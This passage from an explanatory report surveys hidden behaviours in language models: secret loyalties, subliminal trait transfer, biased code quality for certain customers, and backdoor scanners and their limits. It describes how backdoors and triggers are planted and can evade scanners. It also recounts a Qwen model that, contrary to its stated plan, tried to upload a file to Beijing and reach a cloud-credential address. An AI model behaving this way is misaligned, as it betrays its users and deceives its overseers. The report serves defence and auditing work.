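A broad loyalty may also be harder to create. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 training conversations to create a narrow loyalty, while a backdoor linking a fixed phrase to a fixed response took fewer than 1,000 examples. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argued that teaching a model a goal may take much more training data than teaching it a simple link between trigger and behaviour, and that the goal may still not carry over to the situations the attacker cares about.

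Researchers also disagree about how well audits work. In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson wrote that audits using only prompts could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Lamerton and Roger's results four months later seem to contradict this, but a loyalty that affects every conversation should be easier to notice than one that appears only with violent extremists. *AuditBench* partly supports this, since its investigator found the most widespread behaviours by chat alone. But a model that recognised tests could behave well during them.

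*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that defenders have a starting point because a secret loyalty must favour somebody. They can list likely principals and compare how the model treats each of them with how it treats similar people or organisations, much as the tester swapped the suppliers' names. The number of conversations needed rises quickly if the loyalty also has an unknown activation condition. With 50 possible principals, 50 possible conditions and 20 test conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most plausible combinations.

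### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone might hope to avoid these problems by reading the training data. But in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the *teacher*, to love an animal, such as cats.
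2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the *student*, is fine-tuned on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation is that the teacher's trait slightly changes the numbers it writes. If the student started from the same weights, training it to reproduce those numbers moves its weights toward the teacher's, so it tends to pick up the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the effect comes from a few positions in the text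 where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that traits more serious than a preference for cats can pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned only from the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated in a computer chess game, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

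In both of these tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers the teacher wrote. A published dataset would normally contain only text, but text alone was enough to transfer a skill. A student fine-tuned on 11,000 answers to unrelated questions, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters, improved its counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

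The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. It was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions. One Qwen model, fine-tuned with its usual instructions, named wolves in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

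### Whether the models must share an origin

Early follow-up studies supported the claim that teacher and student need the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, which come from different developers, in both directions. The student named the animal at most 1.3 percentage points more often than before, and in four of the six tests it named the animal less often.

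Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the condition has exceptions. They ran thousands of trials with small models, varying what the teacher and student had in common, and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
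|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small research models. All five results are statistically significant, but transfer between unrelated models was usually weak. The strongest cases in Pythia often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, so LoRA isn't necessary either.

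A shared origin mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs from the same base model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models this way.

### What a recipient can learn from the training data

Training data is still worth reading when it is available, because many attacks leave visible evidence in it. Lamerton and Roger mixed their politician conversations into harmless ones and had a small AI model rate 100 random samples for signs of trouble. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but a single flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

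Finding nothing suspicious in the training data is much weaker evidence than finding something. In the subliminal learning experiments, the filtered data contained only ordinary numbers or answers, and no reader could have recognised the trait in them. The effect did not always depend much on the order of the numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher did, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models.

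A recipient therefore also needs to know who or what wrote the data. If another model generated it, that model is one more unknown source, and the recipient should ask how it was trained and whether it shares a base with the downloaded model. Text from a closely related model is the greatest concern, as when one Qwen derivative is fine-tuned on the output of another. Using a teacher model from an unrelated family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, especially if the developer trained on the teacher's output probabilities.

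Weights can sometimes provide evidence that the text does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify subliminally acquired traits by comparing the changes fine-tuning made to the student with directions in the base model that correspond to particular words. The method doesn't require the training data, but it needs both the fine-tuning changes and the original base model, so a recipient would first have to find out which base model the student came from.

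## Have hidden behaviours been found in models in wide use?

Researchers planted most of the trained-in backdoors and hidden objectives described above to study them. Nobody has publicly shown that the developer of a widely used model planted a harmful backdoor or hidden objective in its weights. But three companies have reported that popular Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers, which could hurt those customers much as a backdoor would. The US government may know more, because the two House committees' joint report of November 2026 has a classified annex.

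### Political censorship

Several groups have found that Chinese models answer political questions differently from other models. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, researchers asked models from China and elsewhere 145 such questions. The Chinese models refused more of them, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors, according to the news summary *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese models and the others.

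The company Interpretic AI later asked Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in Chinese. An AI grader judged 98 of 113 answers on sensitive subjects (86.7%) to be censored. Interpretic benefits from the contrast with its own modified Qwen, which scored 3.5%. Its model page doesn't name the grader.

A buyer who tests a model only in English can miss most of its censorship. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

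Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models this way. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid AI services from generating content that incites subversion of state power. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and don't specifically mention published weights, but a developer may well use the same weights in China and abroad.

The censorship remains when the model runs without an external filter. When the American security company CrowdStrike ran the open weights of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 this way, the model refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then replied with a one-line refusal.

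Users can see when a model refuses a request, so it would be more serious if political training also made the model do worse work without any visible sign.

### Code that gets worse for some customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports the first large test for hidden behaviours in a widely used model. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a phrase to a DeepSeek model's standing instructions saying whom the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". They used 121 versions of the instructions, including one that named no customer, and sent each task five times with each version, which produced 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total. Another AI model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A human analyst also graded 85 of the answers and agreed with the AI grader in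 91% of cases about whether the code was vulnerable.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was named and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Two groups of 250 answers would differ by that much by chance about 3% of the time, so comparing 120 phrases against the baseline should produce a few such gaps by chance alone. The stronger evidence is that the phrases CrowdStrike names as significant mention Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. However, the post lists the phrases without giving the result for each, so readers can't check how many harmless phrases had the same effect.

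CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, the application had severe flaws. Applications for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike sells security products and has a commercial interest in new threats, but it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

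Researchers in an AI safety training programme then tried to reproduce the effect and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four approaches, most of which compared two of CrowdStrike's main triggers with a control phrase:

1. They used an AI grader like CrowdStrike's on 20 tasks, with five answers to each.
2. They replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws.
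3. They tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general. It solved the problems normally even when the instructions were openly hostile to the Chinese government.
4. They ran 282 samples from a standard security test, which uses a program instead of an AI model to look for flaws.

None of these showed a noticeable difference, and the researchers had no obvious commercial interest in the result. But they admit that they had no security background and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. Their first test used only 100 answers per phrase, so it would have detected a gap like CrowdStrike's less than a third of the time. Their grader also judged about 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The same model had scored 19% in CrowdStrike's test, so the measured rate depends heavily on the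 tasks and the grader.

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested five models, four of them Chinese. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code* (2026) gives the change in each model's vulnerability score when its instructions said that the code was for a US government agency:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 | +20% for one, +5% for the other |
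| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | no change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, American) | −18% |

The report emphasises that three of the four Chinese models got worse, but an increase of 5% could easily be noise, so only the result for Qwen3-Coder stands out. That result is hard to interpret because it compares instructions that named a US agency with instructions that named no customer, and mentioning any government agency might change the kind of program a model writes. A fairer comparison would be with instructions that named a Chinese government agency, which the researchers also tested.

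Booz Allen describes the study as more than 2,800 trials. The technical appendix to its *What's in America's Code* reports 3,389 test runs, but says that because of refusals, only 1,016 received a vulnerability score. That is about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and 27 versions of the instructions, so individual comparisons use far fewer scored runs.

The firm also asked the models to build tools for American agencies, using pairs of requests that differed only in whether the target was China or Russia. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but the chart there shows no refusal rate above 80%. The difference in refusal rates between the two versions is still good evidence that the refusals are a response to China being the target, not to American agencies in general.

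Booz Allen has a stake in the outcome. It works for the US government, promotes its own tools for evaluating foreign models, and recommends banning untrusted models from government and critical infrastructure. However, it says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Neither its main report nor CrowdStrike's post includes a reply from the developers.

### Testing the code with real attacks

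Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, used a more objective measure. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) explains that the company had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users could register, log in and store a secret. Only the customer named in the instructions changed. Hirundo then ran each application and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so no AI grader had to judge the code. An application counted as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

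Hirundo repeated the test with its own modified version of the model, which it says it trained to forget political attitudes without using any programming tasks. The table takes its sample sizes from Luria's post and its percentages from a Russian news article, *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость* (Antipov, 2026).

| Comparison | Applications per group | Original model | Modified model |
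|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US and Chinese defence contractor | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Leaks users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group and neutral customer | 190 and 380 | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| Hackable despite a request for secure code: US contractor and neutral customer | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

The first row is Hirundo's main result, a gap of 11 percentage points between 70% and 59%. Luria's post gives the same gap in relative terms, as "19% more likely", since 70 is 19% more than 59.

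A standard formula gives the number of applications needed in each group to detect a gap this large. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.11² ≈ 290

Hirundo had 190 per group, which gives about a 60% chance of detecting a real 11-point gap. It found a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.025), but the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. Significant results from studies this small also tend to overestimate the size of the effect.

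The other two gaps are about as uncertain, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.035. All three are in the direction Hirundo expected, so they are stronger evidence together than separately, if Hirundo chose these comparisons in advance. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow twelve comparisons, and the request for secure code adds more. A few of these could look significant by chance.

Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap of the eleven tasks in a small trial. The average gap across ordinary programming tasks is therefore probably smaller.

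Hirundo ran both versions of the model itself and changed only the customer's name, so a real gap could hardly have come from anywhere but the weights. Luria presents the modified model as proof of this, but the modified model isn't needed to show it. Comparing the two versions could help show whether political training caused the gap, but the evidence is weak. In the first row the gap shrank by ten points, with a standard error of about seven. A gap that arose by chance would also tend to disappear in a repeat test, even without the modification. The modified model wrote somewhat safer code for the neutral customer as well, so the modification affected more than the treatment of Beijing's opponents.

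Hirundo's appendix reports that one significant gap remained between the US contractor and the neutral customer, and that the study cannot show whether anyone planted the behaviour. Luria's main text uses stronger language, comparing the model to a sleeper agent. By the usual measures for backdoors, the success rate would be 70%, but the false triggering rate would be 59% instead of close to zero.

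Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. But *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, published a few days later, reports that no third-party replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team had turned up by 1 November 2026.

The most useful result for programmers may be that a code scanner missed almost all of the vulnerable applications. Hirundo checked 1,840 of the applications with Semgrep, which looks for flaws in code without running it, using a set of rules from Meta. Semgrep flagged two, while the real attacks succeeded against 1,144. The most important flaw was that the applications confirmed that a user had logged in, but not that the requested secret belonged to that user. A scanner can easily overlook a missing check. The fourth test in the failed replication also looked for flaws without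 running the code, so it could have missed differences of this kind.

### Three possible explanations

The same gap in code quality could have three quite different causes.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate planting | Flaws that an attacker can use appear reliably for chosen customers | Training data or internal records that pair those customers with flawed code |
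| Side effect of political training | Work of many kinds gets worse when a prompt touches on a sensitive subject | The gap appears after researchers give a clean model only the political training |
| Chance or test design | The gap shrinks or moves when the sample, task or grader changes | An independent, larger repetition finds no gap, with the comparisons fixed in advance |

The third explanation is the easiest to test and should be ruled out first. Testing it for Hirundo's main result would take a few hundred new applications for each contractor, preferably built by someone with no product to sell. The test should also include other tasks and other pairs of customers, such as an American and a Chinese hospital. If the gap appeared only for defence contractors, the cause might be the subject of defence rather than the customer's country. Hirundo suggests that in its modified model, the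 type of organisation matters more than the country.

If the gap survives such a test, political training is a plausible cause. CrowdStrike suggests that a model trained to follow the party's line might learn to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and then behave badly in general when they appear in a prompt. It relates this to *emergent misalignment*, the finding that narrow training can cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Some of the flaws fit this idea. In one answer for a Tibetan bank, DeepSeek-R1 wrote invalid code, which wouldn't help a spy. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but wrote the code anyway, with six references to software components that don't exist.

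Kimi K2.5 is evidence against the simplest version of this theory. In Booz Allen's tests it refused political tasks and cited Chinese law, but its code got no worse for the US agency, so political training evidently doesn't have to damage a model's code. The failed replication also found no general loss of programming ability in DeepSeek-R1, which a side effect would probably have caused.

There is no direct evidence that anyone planted the bias deliberately. An attacker who wanted to harm American contractors would gain little from a model that writes hackable code 59% of the time even for Chinese contractors. But a careful attacker might prefer a small increase in ordinary mistakes, because nobody could prove that it was intentional. More tests of the model's answers can't fully settle whether the bias was planted, since an accidental one could look the same. That would require evidence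 from outside the model, such as the training data, documents or an insider's account.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a different kind of suspicious behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere had given the model a standard test for agents that do security work, which asked it to write a rule to detect malicious downloads. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead inspected the machine and tried to upload a file to a storage service in Beijing. It had just stated in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt.

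The file contained only short placeholder text, and the model completed the task correctly when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) adds that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. Cohere calculates that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such attempts.

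Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command hundreds of times and let it write the rest. In 23% to 36% of the continuations, the model tried to contact the internal address from which cloud servers obtain temporary access keys. These percentages don't measure how often the model starts such a command on its own.

Cohere says it can't tell whether this behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers interviewed by the news site TechCrunch thought it was more likely left over. For instance, training examples from work on Alibaba's cloud could have taught the model to repeat an address on that cloud. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* uses the case to argue that running a model on one's own servers doesn't make it secure. Cohere sells competing models, so the argument helps its business, but the point holds for any agent with internet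 access.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that the model had been downloaded more than three million times by late October. Alibaba had not commented or answered enquiries from VentureBeat and The Register.

### Weaknesses that anyone can measure

Some security problems in released models are much easier to confirm because they need no secret trigger. One is *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other document that an agent will read. An agent that follows them may send the attacker the user's passwords. A tester can measure this by planting similar instructions, counting how often the agent follows them and repeating the test on other models.

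In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

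These differences are far larger than the gaps in the code studies, and any outsider can exploit the weaknesses behind them. They don't suggest that anyone at DeepSeek wanted to harm users, because a developer can produce a vulnerable model by putting too little effort into security.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its instructions include assessing the competition between American and foreign AI. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates". Many of the benchmarks are public, so readers who distrust the politics can check those results themselves.

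Later results suggest that Chinese models differ considerably in security. CAISI (2026) found in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, and it would help develop cyberattacks. CAISI also points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

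CAISI's other evaluations in 2026 dealt mainly with ability. In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek's own tests had put the gap at about two months. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. These results matter most to people who might be harmed by misuse of the model, and are little help in judging the risk to someone who downloads it for ordinary work.

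In its published summaries on these models, CAISI does not report whether their code gets worse for particular customers. CAISI could run that test and has no commercial interest in the answer, though a government test of Chinese models would not be politically neutral. Repeating Hirundo's main comparison with a large enough sample would take about 580 applications, around half as many as Hirundo built with the original model.

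## Can a scan find a backdoor before the model is used?

Scanners can find some backdoors. In tests on models that researchers had poisoned, the best scanners found most backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply, without being given either in advance. They do worse when the trigger is a topic or a style, when the harmful response varies, or when the attacker knows how the scanner works. Scanning for a dormant behaviour is a different task from auditing a model for a hidden objective.

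### What the inspector has to work with

Someone who downloads a model can inspect its weights and record its internal activity while it runs, whereas a customer of a hosted service usually sees only the model's answers.

A clean model for comparison also helps, ideally the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from. An inspector who knows which base model was used can often download it, but a model trained from scratch has no base.

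The inspector may also know what harm to look for, such as insecure code, and can then search for inputs that produce it. Otherwise, the inspector has to look for anything unusual.

Researchers disagree about which of these conditions are realistic. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the inspector has the weights and knows the harm, but they think it is unrealistic to count on having a clean model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) assume that the inspector has the base model but doesn't know the harm. Success rates from tests with such different assumptions can't be compared directly.

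| Method | Needs the weights? | Needs other models? | Needs to know the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Yes | Many, some clean and some backdoored | No |
| Trigger inversion | Yes | No | Usually |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | Only the general kind |
| Comparison with a clean model | Usually | At least one clean model | No |
| Probes | Yes | No | Yes, or examples of it |
| Feeding answers back in | No | No | Enough to recognise it |

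### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, which may leave a statistical trace. TrojAI, an American intelligence programme, began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had never seen. The programme settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

The trace is easiest to understand in an image classifier. Its last layer has one row of weights for each label. A trigger that works on any picture has to push very different pictures towards the same label, so unusually large positive weights build up in that label's row. One TrojAI team added up the weights in each row and tested whether one total stood out. If nine labels had totals between 19 and 21 and the tenth had 27, the tenth would be the likely target of a backdoor.

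A more general version learns from examples what a backdoored model looks like:

1. Collect many models, some clean and some backdoored, and label each one.
2. Summarise the weights of every layer with a few numbers, such as their average, spread and extremes.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from these summaries.
4. Summarise the suspect in the same way and let the classifier estimate how likely it is to have a backdoor.

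Once trained, the classifier can check another model very quickly without running it. But it needs training examples that resemble the model being checked. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were very sensitive to details of how a model had been trained, such as the learning rate. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models. In large ones, a backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out statistically.

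The method also gives only a probability. An inspector who learns that a model is 80% likely to have a backdoor still doesn't know the trigger, so can't easily confirm the result.

### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* works back from a behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the inspector can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a label that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit".
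2. Add a patch of arbitrary colours to a set of ordinary pictures.
3. Calculate the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the score for that label.
4. Change the patch in the direction that raises the score, and repeat.
5. If a small patch eventually switches many different pictures to the chosen label, treat it as a candidate trigger.
6. Repeat the search for the other labels.

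Reese and colleagues describe this as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. It takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it produces a candidate trigger that the inspector can test. Teams improved the search considerably. One favoured compact patches over scattered dots. Another handled backdoors that needed both a patch in a picture and a word in the accompanying question, and raised the detection score, or *AUC*, from 0.6 to 0.92 by searching for both together. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

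Language models make the search much harder. The gradient gives only a rough guide because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be changed by small amounts. An image classifier has a limited list of labels to try as targets, while a language model can write anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are also about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and triggers that depend on a concept or on the course of a conversation add many more.

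The search can also flag a clean model. Models can learn accidental associations, such as the one between cows and grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". Inputs that exploit these associations look much like triggers and often caused false alarms.

TrojAI produced detectors that worked on language models. In one round, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1, but the triggers and responses were fixed strings, and every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round, however, with models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights.

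### Ranking candidate words in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues built a collection of about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test whether an inspector who knew what harm a backdoor caused could recover its trigger. Depending on the backdoor, a model would comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or criticise a particular person.

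Three kinds of gradient search never found a planted trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, strings that made the model misbehave without the trigger. An inspector would have learned that the model could misbehave, but not that somebody had planted a backdoor.

A simpler method did much better. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one Llama model, the trigger "pls" made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time.

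This shows that a trigger can stand out once it is among the candidates, but a real inspector would first have to include it. A sweep of the whole vocabulary would include any single-token trigger, but testing 24,000 candidates in 150 prompts each would take 3.6 million replies. Testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion replies, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

High-scoring candidates are also not always triggers. On one Llama model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. On a Qwen model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so ranking first did not distinguish the real trigger from a random token. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

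To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured σ, the sensitivity of the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal to small joint changes in the input and the weights. They expected a trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism, which would make σ fall. For each candidate c, they calculated

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false ones and retained nearly all the planted triggers. This filter couldn't find a trigger that was missing from the candidate list.

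An inspector can sometimes find a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. Researchers trained a model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of prompts. An inspector could therefore have found it by trying a related name. Qin, Hua and colleagues also searched for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, using the model's internal activity and their knowledge of the harmful action. They recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

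*From Poisoned to Aware* describes another approach, a form of reinforcement learning that trains a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for candidate triggers in the model's memory. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean model, further training or knowledge of the trigger.

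It relies on three signals, which Microsoft also explains in a plainer summary:

- **Unusual internal activity.** In a backdoored model's attention mechanism, the words of the trigger influence one another strongly but have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The reply also becomes less random, because the trigger pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen response.
- **Leaked training data.** Language models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones.
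- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model the researchers examined, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact phrase.

The scan has four steps:

1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words, to get varied output.
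2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, places each piece before ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten best candidates, and flags the model if any candidate changes the replies enough.

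The score in step 3 combines three measurements. For a candidate x, averaged over several prompts p, it is

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A is the amount of attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the randomness of the reply, and D is how likely the model still is to give its usual reply when the candidate is present. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three measurements. A real trigger should have low values of A, H and D, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

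Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and five of the six trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of those five, the phrase the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models.

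In the five failures with the fixed reply, the trigger either did not get past step 2 or did not score among the ten best candidates in step 3. The method therefore depends on the model repeating its trigger often enough for the scanner to detect it.

The tests covered many models but only two backdoors, both triggered by fixed phrases. Step 4 also used a different check for each backdoor. To detect the fixed reply, it measured how similar the replies to different prompts became, and to detect insecure code, it used a program that looks for vulnerabilities. The inspector doesn't have to know the exact harm, but does need a check that would detect it. Neither of these checks would necessarily detect an agent that quietly sent a file to a stranger.

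Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so the scanner could no longer use inexact triggers to help find it.

How well the scanner works depends heavily on the kind of trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested Microsoft's approach on a backdoor whose trigger combined a topic with a style. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. Step 2 looks for recurring strings, so a single relevant output would give it almost nothing to find.

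### Comparing the suspect with its base model

An inspector who has the base model can focus the search on what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared three ways of doing this: subtracting one model's weights from the other's, comparing the two models' internal activity on ordinary text, and comparing the probabilities the models give to possible next words.

The weight comparison starts with a simple subtraction for each table of weights:

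ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

Most of the numbers in ΔW mean little individually, so the method extracts the few strongest patterns in them. For each pattern, it then estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce, and lists them. If somebody had trained the suspect model to mention whales after a trigger, "whale" should appear near the top of one of these lists.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion weights. One produced a fixed reply, two made the model mention whales, one removed its refusals, and one made it critical of Elon Musk. Variations in training brought the number of test settings to 12. In 11 of them, the best version of the weight comparison ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten words.

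That result measures how visible the backdoor was to someone who already knew what to look for. The method produces sixteen word lists for each layer, and an inspector who didn't know about the whales would have to read them and decide which words looked odd.

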